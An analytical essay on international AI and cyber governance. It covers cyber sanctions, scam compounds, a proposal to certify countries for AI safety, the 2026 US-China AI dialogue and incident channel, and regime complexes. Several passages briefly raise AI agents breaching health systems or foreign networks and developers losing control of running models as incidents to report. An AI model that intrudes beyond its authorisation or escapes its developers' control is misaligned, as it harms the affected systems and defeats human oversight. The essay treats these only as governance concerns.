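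Supporters of collective countermeasures can point to 2022, when many governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves although Russia had invaded only Ukraine. Opponents worry that powerful states would make themselves the enforcers, and that one false attribution could lead several states to respond unlawfully. The second worry is stronger in cyberspace, because allies often rely on the same intelligence and would all make the same mistake.

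### Sanctions on hackers

Asset freezes and travel bans are easier to justify in law, and governments use them more openly. The European Union created its cyber sanctions in May 2019 and listed its first targets in July 2020. By May 2025 the list held 17 people and four organizations, an average of about four names a year, while trackers record dozens of state-sponsored operations in a single year. The United States has had a similar power since 2015 and has used it much more often. Britain and Australia also impose cyber sanctions.

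These measures show little sign of deterring governments. The EU's first list included the Russian military unit behind NotPetya, but according to the security company Mandiant, the same unit caused a power cut in Ukraine in October 2022. Intelligence officers seldom need to travel to the EU or keep money there. A listing may still serve the more modest aim of stating publicly what the EU considers unacceptable.

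Sanctions appear to have hurt criminals more. After the United States sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019, victims who paid its ransoms risked penalties themselves. Mandiant later linked the gang to a series of renamed programs and then to LockBit, a ransomware service that many criminals rented. The gang probably switched so that victims could not tell whom they were paying. In May 2024, three months after police seized LockBit's servers, the United States, Britain and Australia named and sanctioned its leader. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Police raids and better backups probably contributed too, so no one can say how much of the fall came from sanctions.

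### The fraud compounds of Southeast Asia

Governments have also responded weakly to the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, even though nobody defends them. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to defraud strangers online. Many had answered fake job advertisements.

Compliance is difficult to secure partly because the UN handles cybercrime and state conduct in cyberspace in separate committees with no formal link. A scam compound protected by officials falls under both. The UN cybercrime convention works through requests for assistance, so it offers little when the authorities who receive the request are complicit. CircleID proposes that the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent cyber forum, spell out when a government knows enough about such a compound to be obliged to act, and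 what it must then do. This would address the managerial school's concern about ambiguity, but it would not change the incentives of officials who profit from the compounds.

Several governments have acted, so CircleID's verdict that "Nothing has happened" is too strong. China pressed armed groups in northern Myanmar to hand over tens of thousands of suspects in 2023. Thailand cut electricity and fuel to compounds across its border in February 2025. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, and sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

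Each of these governments acted mainly for its own citizens or over its own border, and gangs can move when one site closes. ASEAN, the regional organization, works by consensus, and all three host countries are members. Collective pressure on the host governments is still weak because the victims are scattered around the world and no single government bears most of the losses. China and the United States, which took some of the strongest measures, had many victims and the power to act alone.

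### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to enforce AI safety rules through trade. Their plan covers only civilian AI and would work roughly as follows:

1. States found an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each member licenses its AI developers, their largest training runs and big data centres. The suggested thresholds are 10²⁴ operations for a training run and 1,000 specialized chips for a data centre.
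3. The organization checks each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the *country*. National regulators deal with the companies.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them. They may also refuse to sell chips and models to uncertified countries.
5. After a transition period, a country must write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

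The last step addresses states' usual reluctance to join collective sanctions. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to organize to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

Leaving inspections to national regulators keeps foreign inspectors away from a developer's secrets. It also means other countries must trust American and Chinese regulators to inspect the companies that matter most. Poorer countries that lack the staff to monitor companies could ask the organization to do it for them.

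Trager and colleagues base the plan mainly on the international regimes for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The table lists these alongside the Montreal Protocol, which also restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

| Regime | Who judges | What a failing country may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | ICAO audits, and each state decides what to do | Its airlines' access to foreign airports |
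| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization audits, and each state decides what to do | Its ships' easy access to foreign ports |
| Money laundering | Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) review one another | Easy dealings with foreign banks |
| Ozone | The members of the Montreal Protocol | Trade in the banned chemicals and products containing them |

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether other countries meet ICAO's standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. ICAO also helps countries meet the standards. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from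 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously, though much of the improvement came from better aircraft and engines. States also agree on the need to prevent crashes, and no government expects to overtake a rival by neglecting airline safety, whereas some expect to gain by moving faster in AI.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that a blacklist can work without a treaty. Banks become wary of any country it lists, and Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that a place on the "grey list" cuts capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The share of countries that complied with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It is much harder to measure whether money laundering fell. Cambodia left the grey list in February 2023, while fraud compounds were operating there on a large scale. Assessors had looked at its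 progress on an agreed plan of reforms, which a country can make while a profitable crime flourishes. An AI organization that certified countries could likewise approve one for making reforms while the activity they were meant to stop continued.

The Montreal Protocol is the closest match for the trade bans, and it shows where they would be hardest to apply. Members stopped buying ozone-damaging chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later restricted products that contained them, such as refrigerators. This gave outsiders a reason to join. Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with solvents. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, because the finished goods look the same whether or not the chemicals were used.

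Trager and colleagues' proposed import ban covers goods made with the help of uncertified AI models. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a car part or write the software in a washing machine, and programmers now use AI so widely that the ban might cover almost any product. A ban on access to uncertified models would be easier to define, but people can download open models without importing anything, so it would mainly affect large companies that sell AI services openly.

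Trager and colleagues cite the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that agreements with trade provisions are the most likely to succeed. The synthesis supports this claim only indirectly. It found that trade treaties work and that penalties may help other treaties, but this does not establish that trade penalties would make an AI safety treaty work.

### Who could shut out the United States or China?

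The proposal needs a group of states whose markets or supplies the others cannot do without. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and draw in the rest. This is plausible if the United States is among them, because it could add certification to the conditions of its existing export controls on chips. Brazil or India would then have a strong reason to adopt the standards. But the United States would be very unlikely to restrict its own access to chips if its regulator failed to meet them.

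Europe is the most likely to act by restricting imports. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and companies often adopt its rules worldwide to avoid making two versions of a product. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals in this field, describes such unilateral regulation as an alternative to founding a new body. WTO rules allow trade restrictions for safety or national security, although a government may have to show that no milder measure was reasonably available. The greater obstacle is that European companies rely on the models Europe would be refusing. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that regulate American technology companies, so Europe could lose access to chips as well as models if it banned imports.

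China could not easily exclude the United States either, since American companies already sell few AI services there. Both leading AI states have home markets too large, and too many customers elsewhere, for either to force the other into certification through trade restrictions alone. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear exports, and suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI states. Reserved seats would give Washington and Beijing a reason to take part, but also a strong say in the standards others would use to judge them. Certification could spread rules that the two had already agreed on and discipline countries that tried to undercut those rules.

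## Direct channels between the United States and China

Certification would be easier to start if the United States and China already agreed on some rules, and private talks are the most likely way to find out whether they do. A direct channel also lets either government send a warning within minutes instead of waiting for a forum of 190 governments to meet. Leaders can use it to explain an embarrassing accident privately, and officials can share evidence, such as the records of an intrusion, that they would never show to the larger forum.

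### The hotline and the navies

The best-known direct channel, between Washington and Moscow, came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The American and Soviet leaders relied partly on coded telegrams, and American staff took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to link their capitals directly, and the line opened that August.

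The original Washington-Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators didn't have to rush and leaders had time to think before replying. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Operators worked around the clock and exchanged test messages every hour.

During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

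A 1971 agreement required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. Each also had to notify the other if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects that created such a risk.

Before 1972, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The incidents-at-sea agreement of May 1972 barred captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shining searchlights on their bridges. It also required three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. It did not limit the size of either navy or where its ships sailed, so neither side gave up any power. Officers from both navies met every year to review recent incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan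 in 1979 had frozen many other contacts. Dangerous encounters became rarer, though better relations in the early 1970s probably helped too.

Routine contact mattered in both arrangements. Operators used the hotline every hour, even when nothing was wrong, and naval officers already knew whom they would deal with after a collision. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing should start talking regularly before an AI emergency.

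A direct channel cannot restrain a government that is acting deliberately. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange messages about cyber incidents through offices they had set up in the 1980s for nuclear notifications. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. By then Russian military intelligence had stolen and leaked the Democratic Party's emails, according to American prosecutors.

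### The 2015 accord on commercial theft

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried to restrain hacking for commercial gain in September 2015. American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers stole designs and business plans to benefit Chinese companies. Prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and in August 2015 the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions. Xi was due in Washington the next month and sent his security chief ahead for several days of talks.

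The two leaders announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for stalled requests. The accord did not cover ordinary spying, such as the theft of records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, which investigators had discovered that spring. Whether a theft violated the accord also depended on intent, which is hard to prove when a stolen engine design could help both an air force and an aircraft maker.

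The best public evidence on compliance came from *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report in which the American security company FireEye studied 72 hacking groups that it believed worked from China or for the Chinese state. FireEye counted about 60 active intrusions by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused all of it.

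There are three main rival explanations:

- **The threat of penalties.** The decline began around the time of the 2014 charges, and there was a steep drop in the summer of 2015, when Beijing had reason to expect sanctions. This explanation fits the timing best.
- **Military reform.** Xi was tightening control over the armed forces and punishing corruption, which would have discouraged officers from hacking for private customers. At the end of 2015 he moved much of the military's cyber work into a new Strategic Support Force.
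- **Better concealment.** FireEye could count only what it detected, and some of the work may have passed to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. If concealment explained everything, though, FireEye's detection rate would have had to fall by more than five-sixths in about three years, which seems too much.

All three could have contributed, and the monthly counts are not enough to separate their effects. The accord may still have helped Xi avoid sanctions, which never came, in return for a change he already wanted to make.

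China's restraint under the 2015 agreement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with breaking into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general called the hacking a violation of the agreement. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose by disappointing the United States. No neutral body could examine the accusation, and the agreement set no penalty for violations.

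### From Geneva to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

The two governments first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Joe Biden. When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The agreement was probably easy to accept, since neither country is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

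Contacts resumed under Donald Trump through the trade negotiators. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out chip export controls and, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, covered incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Both governments therefore described the exchange they then announced as the "next" one, although some reports called it the first.

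The leaders endorsed the plan during Xi's visit to Washington later that week, and each government published its own list of results. The White House list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place by November. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and schedules the exchange for November. The descriptions otherwise match closely. Both give the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and promise a two-way communication channel for incidents.

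The White House also states that the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not mention this. Asked about it, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The wording could matter in practice because many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which on most accounts do not yet exist. The incidents of 2026 involved ordinary agents, so a channel for "SI incidents" would need to cover such agents to be useful now.

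Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that comparing test methods is safer than comparing results, because sharing methods need not reveal how strong either side's AI models are.

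Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included it.

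Bessent described this understanding in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would rule out ship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which navies have used for decades. The second would allow almost any autonomous weapon once a general had ordered the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but it has a text that the governments can be held to.

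Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported on 21 November that the second round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, and that Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had led the first. It is unclear whether the second round went ahead. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 5 December or said that the incident channel was working, so for now the channel is best treated as agreed but not yet built.

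### What counts as an incident

The September texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

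A definition could follow the 1971 nuclear agreement, which named events that an operator could recognize. For AI, such events might include an agent getting into the other country's power or hospital systems, a developer losing control of a running model, or the theft of a dangerous model's weights. Bessent has said that future talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Governments would probably resist a duty to report stolen weights, because a report would tell a rival, possibly the thief, that a company's defences had failed.

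A government can also report only what it knows. In the Medicare case, OpenAI recorded the breach almost eight weeks after it happened. If the agent had entered a Chinese health system, Beijing might have found the breach first and asked Washington about it, and American officials would have had no information to give. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules that require developers to report quickly to their own governments.

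Even a prompt explanation may not convince a suspicious rival. Suppose that Chinese officials find an American AI agent in their network and think it equally likely that the intrusion was an accident or an attack. Suppose also that Washington would claim an accident after every real accident and after 80% of deliberate attacks. Its message then lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. If Washington also sends the agent's logs, and could produce convincing fakes after only one deliberate attack in ten, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. The figures are invented, but they show why a direct line is much more useful for sending evidence than for sending assurances alone.

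However, logs might reveal how the model works. In September Trump told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News. Officials could limit this risk by agreeing in advance on a short list of records, such as times, network addresses and the commands that the agent ran on the victim's machine. The victim can partly check these records itself.

The military understanding needs the same kind of detail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits were clear. Human approval of a target may add little to the decision if the person has only ten seconds to give it.

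### When Beijing stops answering

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. They have also held maritime safety talks since the late 1990s, which are loosely comparable to the naval reviews under the 1972 agreement. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled that year's maritime talks, along with planned talks between regional commanders and between defence officials. It also suspended cooperation on crime, drugs, migration and climate. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing refused the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Biden and Xi did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023.

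American officials tend to regard direct channels as a safety measure that both sides need most when relations are worst. For Beijing, cutting contact is an easy way to show anger. Chinese analysts also argue that good crisis channels encourage American forces to operate close to China by making accidents less dangerous. This argument has some logic, but it is weaker for AI agents, which could cross a border without anyone in either government deciding to take a risk.

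The two militaries may now improve their own links. The Chinese list of September's results includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two sides are to conclude "as soon as possible". The memorandum would help with ships and aircraft, but it cannot ensure that either side answers the other's calls.

The AI dialogue is vulnerable in a different way because it is part of the trade talks. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which is useful, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end their meetings. The dialogue faced a small test when the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November and China threatened countermeasures. The Shenzhen summit still took place three days later, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain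 chip row*. The trade truce runs out in January. The incident line would be more likely to survive a breakdown if it were separate from the dialogue and staffed by technical specialists who exchange daily test messages.

### Starting with two

The main argument for beginning with the United States and China is that they host nearly all the developers whose systems could cause the worst accidents. Two governments can keep secrets more easily and agree on a text faster than a large group can. Their agreements can also spread to other countries. In November 2015, less than two months after Obama and Xi announced their accord on commercial cyber theft, the G20's leaders endorsed the same rule.

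Rivals may reject an arrangement if they expect the other side to benefit more, a concern known as relative gains. This should matter little for an alert line, which gives neither side a lead, but much more for any limit on models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right, China catching up could weaken support for the dialogue in Washington at the time when the two sides are most likely to misread each other.

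Other countries have a different complaint: a direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about its Medicare portal. The two governments also disagree on where their talks should lead. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" for AI worldwide and wanted the UN to have a central role, Yeni Şafak reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

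None of this justifies delaying an incident line, which other states could join or copy once it worked. The case for keeping model testing between the two countries is weaker. The existing network of AI testing institutes does not include China, so if Washington and Beijing agreed on separate testing practices, America's partners could be left following different ones.

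## Many overlapping bodies or one central organization

If the United States and China agree on their own way of testing AI models, they will add another set of rules to the many that already exist. A government worried about AI agents that break into foreign computers can raise this at the UN, the G20 or the Council of Europe, and none of them can overrule the others. Some researchers and executives would prefer one organization with authority over the whole subject. Others doubt that governments could found such a body, and think it would be slow and easy to paralyse if they did.

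### Seeds, climate and the regime complex

The political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor called this kind of arrangement a "regime complex" in a 2004 study of who owns the genes of crops. In 1983, the UN's food organization had declared plant genes a common heritage that breeders everywhere could use. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity instead gave each state sovereign rights over the plants on its territory. In 1994, the agreements that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO) required members to protect new plant varieties with patents or a similar system. A government drafting a seed law therefore faced inconsistent rules from three bodies.

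Raustiala and Victor called a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" a regime complex. They argued that its rules often develop from the bottom up, because governments discover contradictions between agreements only when they try to apply them.

Robert Keohane and David Victor applied the idea of a regime complex to climate change in 2011. They described a scale from one integrated institution to unconnected fragments, with regime complexes in between. Governments end up with regime complexes because their interests differ and nobody knows which approach will work. A loose set of bodies can treat separate parts of a problem differently and change the rules for one part without reopening the rest. Keohane and Victor also thought a regime complex could be a bad one, with rules that contradict each other or leave nobody accountable for the result.

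### Cyberspace and AI

In 2014 Joseph Nye described cyberspace in the same terms. The rules for internet names were coherent and widely followed, whereas rules on espionage hardly existed. Nye expected each part to develop at its own pace and thought a single regime was unlikely soon. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more pessimistic, citing cyberspace as a warning of how far quarrels between major powers can fragment a field. Nye's view fits the record better, since ICANN kept the domain name system working while UN talks on military conduct repeatedly broke down.

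Hofmann and Pawlak (2023) point out in *Governing cyberspace* that the boundaries of the subject are political. A government can present cyberspace as a matter of crime, trade, security or human rights, and it chooses among these partly to win allies. It may link its proposal to an issue that others care about, such as development aid, or separate out an issue that would lose it votes.

Hofmann and Pawlak describe two stages. First, proposals succeed among like-minded states. For example, the Council of Europe produced the Budapest Convention, and in 2009 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes Russia and China, adopted an agreement on "information security". The resulting rules overlap and conflict, which puts pressure on states that wrote none of them, mostly in the Global South. In the second stage, those states ask for a general-purpose body to resolve the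 conflicts, and the subject moves to the UN. The disputes continue there. In cyberspace they hardened into a split between governments that stress accountability and governments that stress sovereignty, and the UN could make only piecemeal changes. Because this account relies on official documents and years of attending the talks, it traces the arguments well but cannot measure how much each pressure mattered.

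AI governance has followed the first stage closely, with principles from the OECD and a code of conduct from the G7. It has departed from the second because the UN's forum, the Global Dialogue, did not absorb the competition. WAICO's first members signed its agreement nine days after the first Dialogue ended.

Researchers have only recently begun to chart these institutions. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues observed in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that their field had studied uses of AI more than the emerging structure of global rules. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith used a new dataset to track international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024, examining the scale of the complex, the diversity of its members, how densely they overlap, and whether any stands above the rest. No central regulator had emerged in that period. In *The AI governance regime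 complex* (2026), Geith links the rapid growth in institutions to the harm that AI can do across borders.

The best-known bodies fit this description. Of 14 prominent bodies and texts on AI and cyber threats, nine date from 2023 or later. Six are forums and three are treaties, only one of which is in force. The UN has a little internal hierarchy, since the General Assembly can rewrite the terms of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but the Assembly has no such power over WAICO or the Council of Europe. Much activity is also regional. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports that regional forums representing 62% of the world economy have taken flexible approaches to AI safety that suit local needs.

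### Sharing work, shopping for forums and building rivals

Overlap can produce a useful division of labour. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer. The climate treaty could have covered them, but the ozone treaty already had a fund, technical experts and long experience with the manufacturers.

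Nobody planned how international institutions divide the work of governing AI, so there are gaps. The UN's scientific panel and WAICO both exclude military AI, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons partly cover. No institution is clearly responsible for an accident like the Medicare breach, which was neither a weapon nor an act of state hacking.

Forum shopping means taking a proposal to whichever body is most likely to accept it. Until the 1980s, governments discussed patents and copyright mainly at a specialized UN agency, where developing countries had a majority and enforcement was weak. The United States and its allies moved the subject into trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. Those talks produced the 1994 WTO agreement on intellectual property. Developing countries then pressed their case at the World Health Organization, and in 2001 they won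 a WTO declaration confirming that members could override drug patents to protect public health.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that fragmentation mostly benefits powerful states, which have the resources to work in many forums and can abandon those that disappoint them. Weaker states need stable coalitions, which are hard to hold together across many separate meetings. Negotiations over cybercrime partly support this argument, because Russia had the diplomats to take its proposals to the UN after refusing to join the Budapest system. But smaller states also choose among forums, as Kazakhstan did when it presented its agenda on AI security on 6 November 2026 at a meeting of the Aqaba Process, which Jordan founded to coordinate counterterrorism policy.

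States can also create a new body to challenge an old one, which Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called "competitive regime creation" in 2014. In their account, a coalition that is unhappy with an institution and has failed to change it from within looks for another existing body that would serve its purposes, and founds a new one if it finds none. For instance, Germany and others thought the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to wind and solar power, so in 2009 they set up the International Renewable Energy Agency, which any UN member could join. A rival sometimes improves the body it challenges, and in this case the older agency expanded its own work on renewables.

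Realists and institutionalists supplied four expectations about AI and cyber governance. Morse and Keohane add a fifth, that dissatisfied states will build rival bodies when they cannot change the existing ones. This expectation would be weakened if most such states kept to the existing bodies, or if the states that founded rivals had never tried to use the existing ones.

WAICO partly fits this pattern. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so it could not change their AI rules from within. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart to the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI, but oriented to developing countries. It also describes WAICO as the product of a long Chinese effort to shape an alternative system. But China already belonged to the UN and the International Telecommunication Union, which are open to every state, and it uses both. WAICO's agreement also makes supporting the UN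 one of its priorities. WAICO therefore looks more like a rival to Western clubs than to the UN.

Dissatisfaction with those clubs has not united their critics. BRICS leaders met in India in September 2026 and welcomed China's annual AI conference, but Sytnik notes that their declaration did not mention WAICO. The leaders also announced their own training platform, innovation fund and research repository, which will partly duplicate what WAICO offers.

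### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, in Washington on 25 June 2026. It was the first country in its region to do so, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reported in October that Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in WAICO.

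Kazakhstan wants technology from both China and the United States. It developed its national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI, and its schoolteachers use OpenAI's products under a national licence. It also has uranium to sell. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), it mined about 40% of the world's total in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors.

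In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI cooperation, including Pax Silica's members. According to the Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the draft says that membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The draft does not name China, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways".

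The headline claims more than the evidence supports. The draft had no date, and the State Department refused to comment on it. The department still had not sent it by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece in *The Astana Times*. Sytnik adds that WAICO's agreement allows members to join other bodies, and that the American text is a political demand with no expulsion procedure. Kazakhstan has not broken the rules of either.

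A threat of this kind works only if it is believable. Suppose that a country values the American coalition at *a* and the Chinese one at *b*, and that it faces a probability *p* of expulsion from the American one if it stays in both. Staying in both is worth *a* + *b* − *pa* on average, while leaving the Chinese body is worth *a*. The country should leave only if

*p* > *b*/*a*

If *a* is 6 and *b* is 4, the chance of expulsion must exceed two in three. Kazakh officials may reasonably think the risk is lower, because Washington would also lose a supplier of uranium and other minerals if it expelled Kazakhstan. If *b* is larger than *a*, no threat will work.

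Their conduct suggests as much. Four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research (Eurasianet, *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*, 2026). Uzbekistan, which has signed up to WAICO but not Pax Silica, was more open about its aims. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said American companies had the most advanced chips and models, but Chinese models were much cheaper, and "we would like to have access to both".

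Kazakhstan has given up little so far by hedging. Pax Silica is not legally binding. China was the first state to ratify the WAICO agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), so Kazakhstan had not ratified it by early November. Later that month, ten Pax Silica members signed a further declaration in San Francisco and planned five working groups on topics including supply chains and security, as reported in The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. Kazakhstan was absent, but this is poor evidence of a penalty because it was a founders' meeting and most other signatories were absent too. A real test would come if the United States made access to its best chips depend on keeping Chinese equipment and models out of the same data centres.

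Hedging also gives a state only limited influence. *The Astana Times* piece borrows Susan Strange's argument that powerful states set the options from which others choose. Kazakhstan has more choice of suppliers because there are two coalitions, but it cannot make the chips that either side controls.

### The case for a central organization

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Interest soon faded, and in September 2024 a UN advisory body of 39 experts recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue but did not yet recommend an agency.

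*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, is the standard treatment of the question and draws on the history of other regimes. Its strongest argument for centralization is that a single body would have more authority. Environmental negotiators have sometimes softened proposed trade restrictions for fear of conflict with the WTO, which had more authority than their own organizations. Separate AI bodies might likewise give way whenever their rules conflicted with trade law.

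A central organization would also save governments effort. If ten bodies each met for two weeks a year, a ministry with two AI specialists would have to keep one of them abroad for 20 weeks or miss meetings where others write the rules. With one body, it could attend every meeting. Governments would also find it harder to pick whichever forum favors them, though Cihon, Maas and Kemp accept that such forum shopping sometimes helps, as it did when developing countries sought cheaper medicines.

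But they warn that large organizations are slow. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to negotiate a 26% tariff cut. The trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to reach a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of size because the later round also covered services, farming and patents. However, a central AI body would also be tempted to add subjects.

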